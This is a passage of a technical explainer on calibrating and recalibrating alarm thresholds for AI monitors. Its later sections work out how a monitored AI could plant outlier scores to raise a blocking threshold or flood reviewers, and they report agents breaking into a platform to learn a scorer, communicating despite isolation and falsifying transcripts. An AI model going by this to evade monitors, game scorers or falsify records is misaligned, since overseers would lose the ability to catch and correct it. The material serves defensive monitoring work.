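The simplest check is to plot each quantile of the new scores against the same quantile of the old ones (a quantile–quantile plot). If nothing has changed, the points lie on the diagonal. A shift in the population moves the whole line, here to a slope of 1.25, while outliers move only the last few points far upwards.

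The last row of the table is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The test compares the shares of old and new items at or below each possible score, and the statistic is the largest difference. With 1,000 scores in each sample, a difference above 0.061 is significant at the 5% level, so the test would normally detect the population shift. It would not detect the outliers, because a share ε of outliers can change the statistic by at most ε.

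Actual drift tests also need a large change before they raise an alarm. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) mixed attacks into ordinary traffic, slowly raising their share from zero to 30%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores detected all 100 such campaigns, but by the time it did, attacks made up a median of 13.4% of arriving items. Their own method, which counts items whose verdict is probably wrong, detected attacks at 11.5%. It also raised an alarm on 14 of 90 streams without added attacks, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised none.

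*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026), on panels of language models that may include adversaries, uses a sensible baseline for such tests by first measuring how much two halves of clean data differ by chance. That difference was 0.033. A change affecting a fifth of the new data produced a difference of 0.074, but one affecting a tenth produced only 0.036, which is hard to tell from chance.

Contamination of 1% of traffic can disable a threshold with a 1% target, and a tenth of traffic is ten times that amount. A drift alarm is therefore good evidence that the population has changed, but the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence about the few top scores that set the threshold, so someone still has to read the items with those scores.

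### Four ways to handle the threshold

A fixed threshold requires the least computation, and live outliers can't move it. Schirmer and colleagues recommend a single threshold partly because it adds almost no computation. But a fixed threshold's false alarm rate changes as the traffic changes.

A rolling window recomputes the threshold from the most recent scores, such as the last 1,000. An outlier has its full effect until it leaves the window, then has none. A longer window dilutes a short burst of outliers but takes longer to reflect a real change.

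An exponentially weighted average gives older scores gradually less weight. After each score s, the operator updates the mean by m ← m + λ(s − m), updates the variance the same way, and sets the threshold three standard deviations above the mean. As with any mean, a larger outlier shifts the average more.

Barber and colleagues use similar weights more robustly, by taking a weighted quantile. A score that arrived i items ago gets weight ρ^i, with ρ just below 1. If scores are independent, the guarantee weakens by at most twice the weighted average distance between the old scores' distributions and the new one's. Small weights on old scores therefore limit the damage from drift, but they also reduce the effective number of scores. With ρ = 0.999, the weights sum to about 1,000, so ten recent outliers are enough to disable a 1% threshold.

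The fourth option is an online quantile tracker, which stores only the current threshold q. After each score, it applies

q ← q + η(1[s > q] − α)

where α is the target alarm rate, η is a fixed step size and the bracket is 1 if the score exceeds q and 0 otherwise.

The table compares the methods on the old traffic from the example. The weighted average uses λ = 0.001 and the tracker uses η = 0.01.

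| Method | Threshold | After one score of 1.00 | Scores of 1.00 in a row that disable it | Items until it is below 0.20 again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.184 | 0.184 | – | – |
| 11th largest of the last 1,000 | 0.182 | 0.186 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Weighted mean + 3 standard deviations | 0.160 | 0.192 | 104 | 4,300 |
| Quantile tracker | 0.184 | 0.194 | 83 | 8,500 |

The window is the easiest to disable with a burst but the quickest to recover. The tracker resists a burst well but takes a long time to come back down.

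### Why the size of an outlier doesn't matter to the tracker

Suppose q is 0.180, α is 1% and η is 0.01. A score of 0.20 raises an alarm, so q rises by 0.01 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.0099, to 0.1899. A score of 0.95 would have raised q by the same amount. A score of 0.04 raises no alarm and lowers q by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, to 0.1799. It takes 99 items without an alarm to undo one alarm, so q stays level on average only when 1% of scores exceed it.

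If the operator derives the step size η from recent scores, a single outlier can again have a large effect on the threshold, which a fixed η avoids. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, usually set η to a tenth of the highest recent score. If that highest score has been 0.20, a single score of 1.00 makes every later step five times as large until it drops out of the recent data.

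The tracker's alarm rate is guaranteed to approach its target, α, as it processes more items. Over T items, q changes by η × (number of alarms − αT). If scores lie between 0 and 1, q can never leave that range by more than one step, because it falls when it is above 1, where no score can exceed it, and rises when it is below 0, where every score does. The number of alarms therefore differs from αT by at most (1 + η)/η, which is 101 for η = 0.01. After 20,200 items, the alarm rate must be within half a percentage point of the target. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, stresses that this holds for any sequence of data, without probabilistic assumptions.

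The textbook's theorem also covers steps that shrink over time, which *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) studies. Shrinking steps let the threshold settle when traffic is stable. But if the steps shrink in proportion to 1/√t from the same starting size, the worst-case number of items needed to reach the same accuracy grows from 20,200 to about 400 million.

The guarantee covers all alarms, not just false ones, so a monitor can meet it while missing attacks. If 2% of traffic consists of attacks that score 1.00, q climbs for about 8,000 items until it is close to 1. From then on the alarm rate is 1%, as guaranteed, but the monitor flags only about half of those attacks and misses every attack with a lower score.

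### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method from which the tracker descends. It keeps a set of past scores and adjusts the share of them that should lie above the threshold, instead of moving the threshold directly. After each item,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if item t exceeded the threshold and 0 if not. The next threshold is the quantile of the past scores with a share αₜ₊₁ above it. An outlier in the past scores counts only by its rank.

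The long-run error rate again converges to α for any data. In tests on share prices, the researchers aimed for intervals that would miss a stock's volatility on 10% of days. They chose four stocks because the ordinary method failed on them. With a rolling window of 1,250 days and a constant α, the miss rate moved far from 10%, most visibly for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the same window, the adaptive version kept the rate close to 10%. So recent data alone may not be enough, and correcting for observed errors can help.

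Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005, which is too large for a 1% target. One alarm cuts αₜ from 0.01 to 0.00505, and a second cuts it to 0.0001. A third, from a score above all the past ones, makes αₜ negative. The threshold then becomes infinite, and the monitor can't raise an alarm for about a hundred items. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that tracking the threshold directly avoids this.

The set of past scores also needs updating. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) often uses only the most recent scores, because a fixed set describes the data poorly once the data shift.

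Forecasters eventually learn the true value and can count their errors, but a monitor's operator can't tell from an alarm whether it was false. Either method can therefore control the false alarm rate only if the operator updates it with items that a reviewer has found harmless. T in the guarantee is then the number of reviewed items.

### Two feedback errors

#### Removing everything the monitor flags

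Excluding flagged items from the next calibration looks prudent, since some of them are attacks. But suppose there are no attacks at all and the target is 1%. The first threshold flags the top 1% of harmless items. The operator removes them and sets the next threshold to flag 1% of what is left, which is again harmless. A share of 0.99² of harmless traffic now passes, and after k rounds the share flagged is

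1 − 0.99^k

This share reaches 2.0% of harmless traffic after two rounds, 9.6% after ten and half after 69. In the running example, the threshold falls from 0.184 to 0.094 in ten rounds. Each round applies the same mistaken blind trimming to data that the previous round already trimmed.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured a related effect in a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. The monitor compares each estimate of a machine's remaining life with the last few estimates it accepted. Because that history leaves out rejected estimates, the monitor keeps comparing new estimates with outdated ones after a real shift, and may reject a run of them. With a history of five estimates, it escalated 14.0% of harmless cases, against a target of 5%.

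The researchers corrected this by replaying whole machine histories through the running monitor, including rejections, and raising the thresholds until the average rate met the target. The share escalated fell to 3.4%. Any operator whose alarms affect later calibration can do the same with enough independent histories, which means at least 19 for a 5% target.

#### Keeping everything

If the operator removes nothing, the attacks in the data raise the threshold. The next table shows where a 1% threshold settles as attacks make up a larger share of traffic, with attack scores spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.55.

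| Attacks in traffic | Threshold | Detection rate | Attacks caught per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.184 | 73% | – |
| 0.5% | 0.201 | 70% | 3.5 |
| 1% | 0.226 | 65% | 6.5 |
| 2% | 0.310 | 48% | 9.6 |
| 5% | 0.450 | 20% | 10.0 |

The monitor flags 1% of traffic in every row, so the alarm rate would stay flat while attacks became ten times as common. When attacks rise from 2% to 5% of traffic, the monitor catches hardly any more of them.

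Labelled trimming at each recalculation would avoid both errors. But on a service with a million items a day, 1% is 10,000 flagged items, which is usually too many to read.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The most useful safeguard is a labelled random sample of live traffic, drawn before any threshold is applied so that flagged items are as likely to be included as any others. Reviewers remove the attacks, and the operator uses the remaining harmless items to set the next threshold. Chen and colleagues prove that, with m independent harmless items, the true false alarm rate exceeds its target by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 items and 95% confidence, this bound is 4.3 percentage points, which is too loose for a 1% target. The certified ranks described earlier need far fewer items, since 473 harmless items are enough to set a 1% threshold that withstands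 one outlier.

At two minutes each, 473 items take about 16 hours to review, and reviewers have to read users' private conversations. In Sandoval and Topcu's tests, a repair after a drift alarm took a median of 600 labels, although a language model supplied them. The sample is also a poor way to measure detection, because if one item in a thousand is an attack, 473 items will probably contain no attacks.

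The next safeguard is a limit on how far one update can move the threshold, such as 10%. With that limit, eleven outliers in a window could raise a threshold of 0.184 only to 0.202, instead of 1.00. The limit also guards against threshold-setting rules that fail outright. In 116 of 864 experiments by Dang and colleagues, an automatic search for the threshold with the best F1 score chose one that rejected every item.

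Limiting each update to 10% slows the response to real change. If all harmless scores rise by 25%, the threshold takes three updates to catch up, and the false alarm rate is still 1.7% after the first. The limit also delays a persistent error without preventing it. Eighteen increases of 10% take the threshold from 0.184 to above 1, and when the operator keeps removing flagged items, each change from the fourth round on is small enough to fall within the limit.

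To catch slow errors, the operator can apply a frozen reference threshold to the same traffic as the moving threshold and compare the shares they flag. The reference threshold comes from a carefully reviewed calibration set, and live scores cannot change it.

| Situation | Moving threshold flags | Frozen threshold flags |
|---|---|---|
| All harmless scores 25% higher | 1% | 2.5% |
| 2% of traffic is attacks, and the operator keeps everything | 1% | 2.4% |
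| The operator has removed flagged items for ten rounds | 9.6% | 1% |

The extra comparison takes almost no compute. But a new version of the monitor may score the same items differently, so the operator has to store the reviewed items and score them again after each change. Storing them also creates a privacy risk. A reference built from live data is still worse, because an attack can shift it. Arunkumar and colleagues found that no sensitivity setting stopped an attacker who shifted the accepted history in small steps, and that only a reference outside the attacker's influence would.

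The first two rows of the table look nearly the same, so the last safeguard is human review when the two thresholds diverge. The operator should decide in advance how large a divergence triggers a review, for example when one threshold flags twice as many of the last 10,000 items as the other. Reviewers then read a random sample of the items that lie between the two thresholds. None of these items are attacks in the first row and about a third are in the second, so a sample of twenty will almost certainly show which case applies.

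The frozen threshold is safer to use during the review. It causes some extra false alarms for a few days if harmless scores have risen, but the moving threshold could let attacks through. Reviewers have to be available at short notice, and some reviews will turn out to be unnecessary, as the 14 false drift alarms in Sandoval and Topcu's test suggest.

After a real change, the operator will eventually need a new frozen reference, which should contain only reviewed harmless items. In five sequences of attack campaigns, Sandoval and Topcu updated their reference for normal traffic after each successful repair to include the latest type of attack. In the longest sequence, attacks ended up as 54% of the reference. The next campaign, which involved fraud, raised no alarm, and neither did a later campaign in another sequence, although both types of attack had always raised an alarm when mixed into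 ordinary traffic. Without an alarm, these campaigns were not reviewed or labeled, so the random sample should follow a fixed schedule even when the two thresholds agree.

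## Whether a monitored AI could plant outliers on purpose

When an operator recomputes a threshold from live traffic, many of the scores are for the monitored AI's own outputs. An AI that can influence those scores can, in principle, influence the threshold. It might plant scores by producing outputs today that shift the threshold, so that a harmful action tomorrow gets only a second look, or none, when the monitor would otherwise have blocked it. An operator can limit the effect of planted scores without knowing whether any AI would try this.

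### A higher threshold or a flood of alarms

High scores planted in the calibration set raise the alarm threshold, and the monitor then misses attacks. High scores planted on live items set off alarms, and enough of these can hide the one that matters. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) distinguishes the same two dangers for detectors in computer networks. An attacker can train a detector to accept an attack, or send so much nonsense that the operator turns the detector off.

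Suppose a service handles 100,000 items a day, 1,000 of them raise an alarm, and reviewers read all 1,000. If another 1,000 harmless items score high and reviewers can still read only 1,000 alarms, picked at random, they have only a 50% chance of reading any given attack. The operator might raise the threshold until there are 1,000 alarms again. If the new items have the highest scores, they account for all the remaining alarms, and every attack passes. The extra items have the same effect as a contaminated calibration set, although the operator moved the threshold by hand.

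An AI could hardly cause a flood of alerts by planting low scores in the calibration set, because low scores barely affect a threshold chosen by counting down from the highest score.

### Four conditions

A monitored AI can use planted scores to raise a threshold only if its outputs enter the calibration data. They do whenever an operator recomputes the threshold from recent traffic. A monitor for a company's internal agent may get nearly all of its data from one model.

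The AI also has to predict its scores, at least roughly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents showed an interest in scoring when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each answer. But an AI that wants a high score probably needs less knowledge of how it is scored than one that wants a low score.

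An AI could plant outliers more easily if it knew when it was being measured. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. But a model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily know which of its outputs will end up in a calibration set.

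Third, the AI has to act consistently across many items. Separate runs of a model usually share no memory, so they would need either a way to communicate or the same inclination in every run. About 1,200 of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some risked failing their own task to gain information for the others, but their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, reports that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

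The last condition, that nobody labels the extreme scores, is up to the operator. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, judges that current AIs still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, because recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. A reviewer who opened the planted items would therefore have a fair chance of noticing something. However, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so the reviewer needs a log that the AI cannot edit.

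No public report up to early December 2026 appears to describe an AI planting outliers in a monitor's calibration data. The Hugging Face incident comes closest, but those agents were trying to pass their own tests by fooling a scorer. Moving a threshold would bring a benefit only later, and perhaps only to other runs. The agents that risked their own tasks for the group make this more plausible than it would have seemed a year earlier.

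The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no monitored AI has planted outliers, because planted scores would look like ordinary outliers to an operator who doesn't read the items behind them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. It therefore makes sense to work out how much damage planted scores could do.

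### Two thresholds with 1% planted scores

Suppose a cascade has a review threshold at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores and a blocking threshold at the 99th. Items between the two get a second look. Now let planted scores make up 1% of the calibration set, all of them higher than any clean score. By the formula for contaminated calibration sets, (α − ε)/(1 − ε), the share of clean traffic above the review threshold falls from 10% to

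(0.10 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 9.1%

For the blocking threshold, the same formula gives (0.01 − 0.01)/0.99, or zero, so that threshold rises to the top of the clean scores. The review threshold hardly moves.

The table shows the effect on attacks for a calibration set of 1,000. As in earlier examples, harmless scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.04, and attack scores are spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.55. The planted scores are all 1.00.

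| | No planted scores | 10 planted scores | 11 planted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review threshold | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Blocking threshold | 0.182 | 0.299 | 1.00 |
| Attacks blocked | 74% | 50% | 0% |
| Attacks given a second look | 18% | 41% | 91% |
| Attacks passed without a look | 8% | 9% | 9% |

Very few additional attacks pass without a second look. The planted scores mostly cause attacks that the monitor used to block to get a second look instead, so the outcome depends on how good that second look is. If it catches 80% of the attacks it receives, the cascade stops 88% of all attacks with a clean set, 83% with ten planted scores and 73% with eleven. A monitor with only the blocking threshold would stop 74%, 50% and 0% in the same three cases.

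Pushing the review threshold to the top of the clean scores would take 100 planted scores, ten times as many. Unfortunately, the threshold with the most severe consequence in a cascade is also the easiest to move.

The AI can't plant these scores without being noticed, though. Every planted item in the example scores above the old blocking threshold, so the monitor has already blocked it. The scores do harm only if the operator puts blocked items back into the calibration data without checking what they were.

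### What a robust estimator caps

Setting the threshold at the median plus three scaled MADs limits the effect of each planted score but doesn't remove it. As the influence function showed, a score slightly above the median moves the median as far as a score of 1.00 does.

The next table shows the effect of replacing 50 of 1,000 scores. The clean scores follow a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the nine ordinary scores in the running example.

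| Rule | Clean set | 50 scores of 1.00 | 50 scores of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 0.091 | 0.72 | 0.092 |
| Median + 3 scaled MADs | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

A score of 0.06 is ordinary, and no outlier check would flag it. But fifty scores of 0.06 move the robust threshold exactly as far as fifty scores of 1.00 do, and they move it slightly further than they move the fragile threshold. Trimming and winsorizing have the same weakness, because moderate scores fall inside the range these methods keep.

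The cap is still very useful in practice. No choice of 50 planted scores can raise the robust threshold in this example by more than about 0.004, whereas 50 scores of 1.00 make the other rule nearly useless. The cap grows with the planted share, to about 0.009 at 10%. The operator therefore needs to know how large that share could be, which a robust estimator can't determine.

### Bounds from network security

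Computer security researchers have studied this problem for about two decades, with human attackers in mind. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice et al., 2018) reports that the first practical attacks targeted spam filters and anomaly detectors. Spammers could send emails full of words that normally appear in legitimate mail. A filter trained on these emails raised far more false alarms by blocking legitimate mail. An early defence measured how each training email changed the filter's performance and discarded the harmful ones. This worked against some attacks, but it required retraining the filter once for every email, like the leave-one-out checks described earlier.

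Kloft and Laskov gave the clearest bounds on how far planted data can shift a detector. Their detector represents each web request as a point in space, averages n recent requests to find a centre, and raises an alarm if a new request lies more than a fixed radius from it. Only requests that raise no alarm update the centre, so a planted request must fall within the radius to have any effect, and it can then move the centre by at most 1/n of the radius.

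How far an attacker can move the detector's centre depends on how much past data the detector keeps. If it keeps everything, i planted requests move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so moving it by two radii takes about 6.4n requests. If it keeps only a fixed amount, the bound becomes i/n, and 2n requests are enough. Discarding old data lets the detector follow real changes in traffic, but it also makes the attack much easier.

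These figures assume that the attacker controls all the new traffic. If planted requests make up only a share ν, harmless requests keep pulling the centre back. On average, each new request pushes the centre away by ν/n radii, while the harmless ones return it by (1 − ν)D/n, where D is the distance it has already moved. The two cancel out at

D = ν / (1 − ν)

Even an attacker with unlimited time can't push the average displacement beyond this. With 5% of the traffic, the limit is 0.053 radii.

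The formula can also be solved for the share of traffic an attacker must plant to hide a particular attack. Kloft and Laskov calculated this share for 20 types of attack, using 2,950 real web requests as harmless traffic, and got values from 5.5% to 15.2%. For one attack with a predicted share of 15.2%, the simulated attack failed when planted requests made up 14% of traffic and succeeded at 16%. The bound is therefore close to what an attacker can achieve, at least if the attacker knows the detector's exact state, as Kloft and Laskov assumed.

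There is a complication. As the centre moves, some harmless requests end up outside the radius, and because the detector rejects them, they stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov's defence is to stop updating and return to a safe earlier state once the false alarm rate passes a limit α. The bound then becomes

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With 5% planted traffic and a limit of 0.5% false alarms, this is 0.058 radii, hardly more than before.

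These reassuring numbers don't carry over directly to an AI monitor. An outsider would struggle to produce 15% of a busy website's traffic, but an agent produces everything in its own log. It can plant as many outliers as it likes until its strange behaviour makes someone step in. The bound also applies to an average in which each point can have only a small effect. A strict blocking threshold doesn't limit the effect of single points in this way, as the two-zone example showed.

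#### Filters and the points they miss

Paudice and colleagues tested whether an outlier filter could clean a simple classifier's training data after attacks that earlier researchers had called optimal because they did the most damage to the learning algorithm. The filter removed much of that damage because the planted points, which were not designed to look normal, lay far from the genuine ones.

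A cruder attack, which only changed the labels on some examples, did less damage to an unprotected classifier. But its planted points were much harder to detect, and with the filter in place it did more damage than the other attack. The stress test for calibration sets therefore also needs moderate planted scores.

### Experiments on a water plant

Industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and valves, are a closer parallel to a monitor that learns from its own traffic. Researchers often use data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for security research in Singapore. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested a neural network that learns how the plant's sensors normally behave and raises an alarm when readings differ too much from its reconstruction of them. The paper assumed an attacker who knew everything about the network and could falsify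 sensor readings. The network retrained only on data that had raised no alarm.

Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten recorded attacks by planting data, but they succeeded with only four, and only after making those attacks much smaller. One of the four didn't need any planted data, because the reduced attack was already below the alarm threshold. Giving the network two more related sensors stopped the other three, and a lower threshold stopped the one that hadn't needed planted data.

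*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), a follow-up with the same lead author, was less reassuring. It simulated seven attacks on the same plant and could hide most of them. When the network took only two readings at a time as input, one method hid all seven attacks with between 1 and 11 planted samples. With thirty readings, it failed to hide one attack and needed between 5 and 39 samples for each of the others. Lower thresholds also made planting harder or impossible, and the operators could have cut the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms.

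The attacks probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. Many of the recorded attacks pushed a sensor far beyond any value in the training data, while the simulated ones were more moderate. In both studies, a detector that checked more related information was harder to contaminate. Lowering the threshold, the easy remedy, may not be an option for an AI monitor, because its scores for harmless and harmful cases usually overlap.

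In August 2026, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues compared 11 detectors on the SWaT data (*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*). They added real attack samples, equal to 1% to 10% of the clean set, to the supposedly normal training data and measured the F1 score on clean test data. They also ran tests in which they chose attacks that resembled normal data or added noise to normal samples. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the largest loss in any test.

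| Detector | F1, clean training data | F1 after adding 1% random attack samples | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.398 | 0.660 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.335 | 0.648 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.874 | 0.305 | 0.674 |
| Neural network for sequences | 0.881 | 0.440 | 0.442 |
| Principal components | 0.813 | – | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | – | 0.000 |
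| Robust covariance | 0.726 | – | 0.126 |

The first three detectors compare a new observation with its nearest neighbours in the training data. A few attack samples planted in that data are enough to give a later attack close neighbours, which makes it look normal. This weakness didn't show up in tests on clean data, where the detectors did well. The planted samples change the scores themselves, so even a clean calibration set wouldn't undo the effect.

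The robust covariance method starts from a trimmed centre, as a textbook on robust statistics would recommend. But it had the lowest F1 on clean data, and its F1 still fell more under contamination than that of the principal components method. The isolation forest's F1 did not fall, but it missed 42% of attacks even before contamination. Operators should therefore test a detector on contaminated data, even if it is called robust.

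Ozbek and colleagues chose each threshold on clean, labelled data, which they say may be optimistic. They also didn't optimise the planted samples against any particular detector. They cite a 2009 study of network traffic detectors by Rubinstein and colleagues, in which poisoning distorted principal components in particular. A method that is stable when outliers are planted carelessly can therefore still be fragile against an attacker who chooses them carefully.

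There is little research on deliberate contamination of anomaly detectors. The survey *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (Yuan and Wu, 2022) lists 23 approaches, and only two of them are studies of poisoning attacks, including one by Kloft and Laskov.

### Defences

#### Data the AI cannot influence

The safest calibration set contains nothing that the monitored AI could have influenced, so the AI can't plant outliers in it. An operator can build one from tasks done by people or by an older model that the operator trusts more. The drawback is that the new model may write longer answers or use different tools, so its harmless items may score differently from those in the calibration set.

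It is better to draw calibration items at random from ordinary work after the AI has finished it, so that the AI can't know in advance which outputs will be used for calibration. Special calibration sessions are not a good substitute, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently than it does at work, even if it has no plan to move a threshold.

An intermediate option is to let live data lower the threshold automatically but require a labelled sample before raising it. Planted high scores then can't raise the threshold until a person has looked at them. This causes extra false alarms whenever harmless scores really do rise. Chance variation would also gradually lower the threshold, so the operator has to review it on a schedule even if nothing seems wrong.

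#### A cap on each source

If each conversation can contribute only one score to a set of 1,000, eleven planted scores have to come from eleven conversations. A similar cap for each account works well against a single user but less well against the AI, which takes part in every conversation. It still prevents one bad run from deciding a threshold.

If the operator keeps only the highest score from each conversation, as Gao's rule does for repeated attempts at a task, a single planted item contaminates the whole conversation. If 1% of items are planted at random, almost 10% of ten-item conversations contain at least one. The operator cannot avoid this when the threshold applies to whole conversations, but for a threshold on single items, it is safer to keep a randomly chosen score from each conversation.

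Differential privacy similarly limits how much any one training example can change the trained model, usually by adding noise. Yuan and Wu list it as a way to improve robustness. The protection weakens as the number of planted examples grows, so it is still necessary to limit their share of the training data.

#### Alarms on threshold movement

Kloft and Laskov's rule of stopping updates when false alarms rise would miss the simplest attack on an alarm threshold, which is to raise it. In their setting, planted requests shifted the accepted region, so harmless requests on the other side fell outside it and caused false alarms. Raising a threshold on a single score only reduces false alarms. An operator should therefore investigate an unexplained fall in alarms as well as a rise, and compare the moving threshold with a frozen one.

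If a monitor has two thresholds, the operator can also check whether their ratio has changed. In the two-zone example, the blocking threshold was about twice the review threshold before the planting and about three times as high afterwards. A 25% rise in all harmless scores would have raised both thresholds by 25% and left the ratio the same. A changed ratio doesn't prove that anyone planted outliers, because a new group of unusual but harmless users could have the same effect. But it is a reason for the operator to read the highest-scoring items before accepting the new threshold.

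#### Random audits and labelled extremes

A small share of planted scores can move a strict threshold only if they are at the very top, where reading the highest-scoring items will find them. That check misses moderate planted scores, but these must make up a much larger share of the data to have a noticeable effect, and auditing items at random, regardless of score, is good at finding large shares. If 5% of the items are planted, reading 59 random items gives a 95% chance of including at least one.

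Both depend on the reviewer recognising a planted item, which is harder when the item scores 0.06 and looks like everything around it. Both also depend on trustworthy records. Rein argues that operators should treat an AI's transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, and protect the security-critical systems that record and display them. A second record that the AI can't reach, such as the network's own log of its connections, lets a reviewer check whether a transcript is complete.

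The hardest case for reviewers is a planted item that really is harmless. An agent might repeatedly do something that looks alarming but damages nothing. A reviewer would correctly label each item harmless, and labelled trimming would correctly keep it in the calibration set. The threshold would then rise, as it did in Xiao's test of the email monitor. If the operator leaves these items out instead, the threshold stays where it was, but the agent's odd actions keep raising alarms, and reviewers have a large number of them to check.

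No threshold avoids both problems. Reviewers can help by recording both whether the action was harmful and whether the task gave the agent any reason for it. If alarming actions without a reason become more common, the operator should keep the old threshold, restrict or stop the agent, and find out why before using its data for calibration again.
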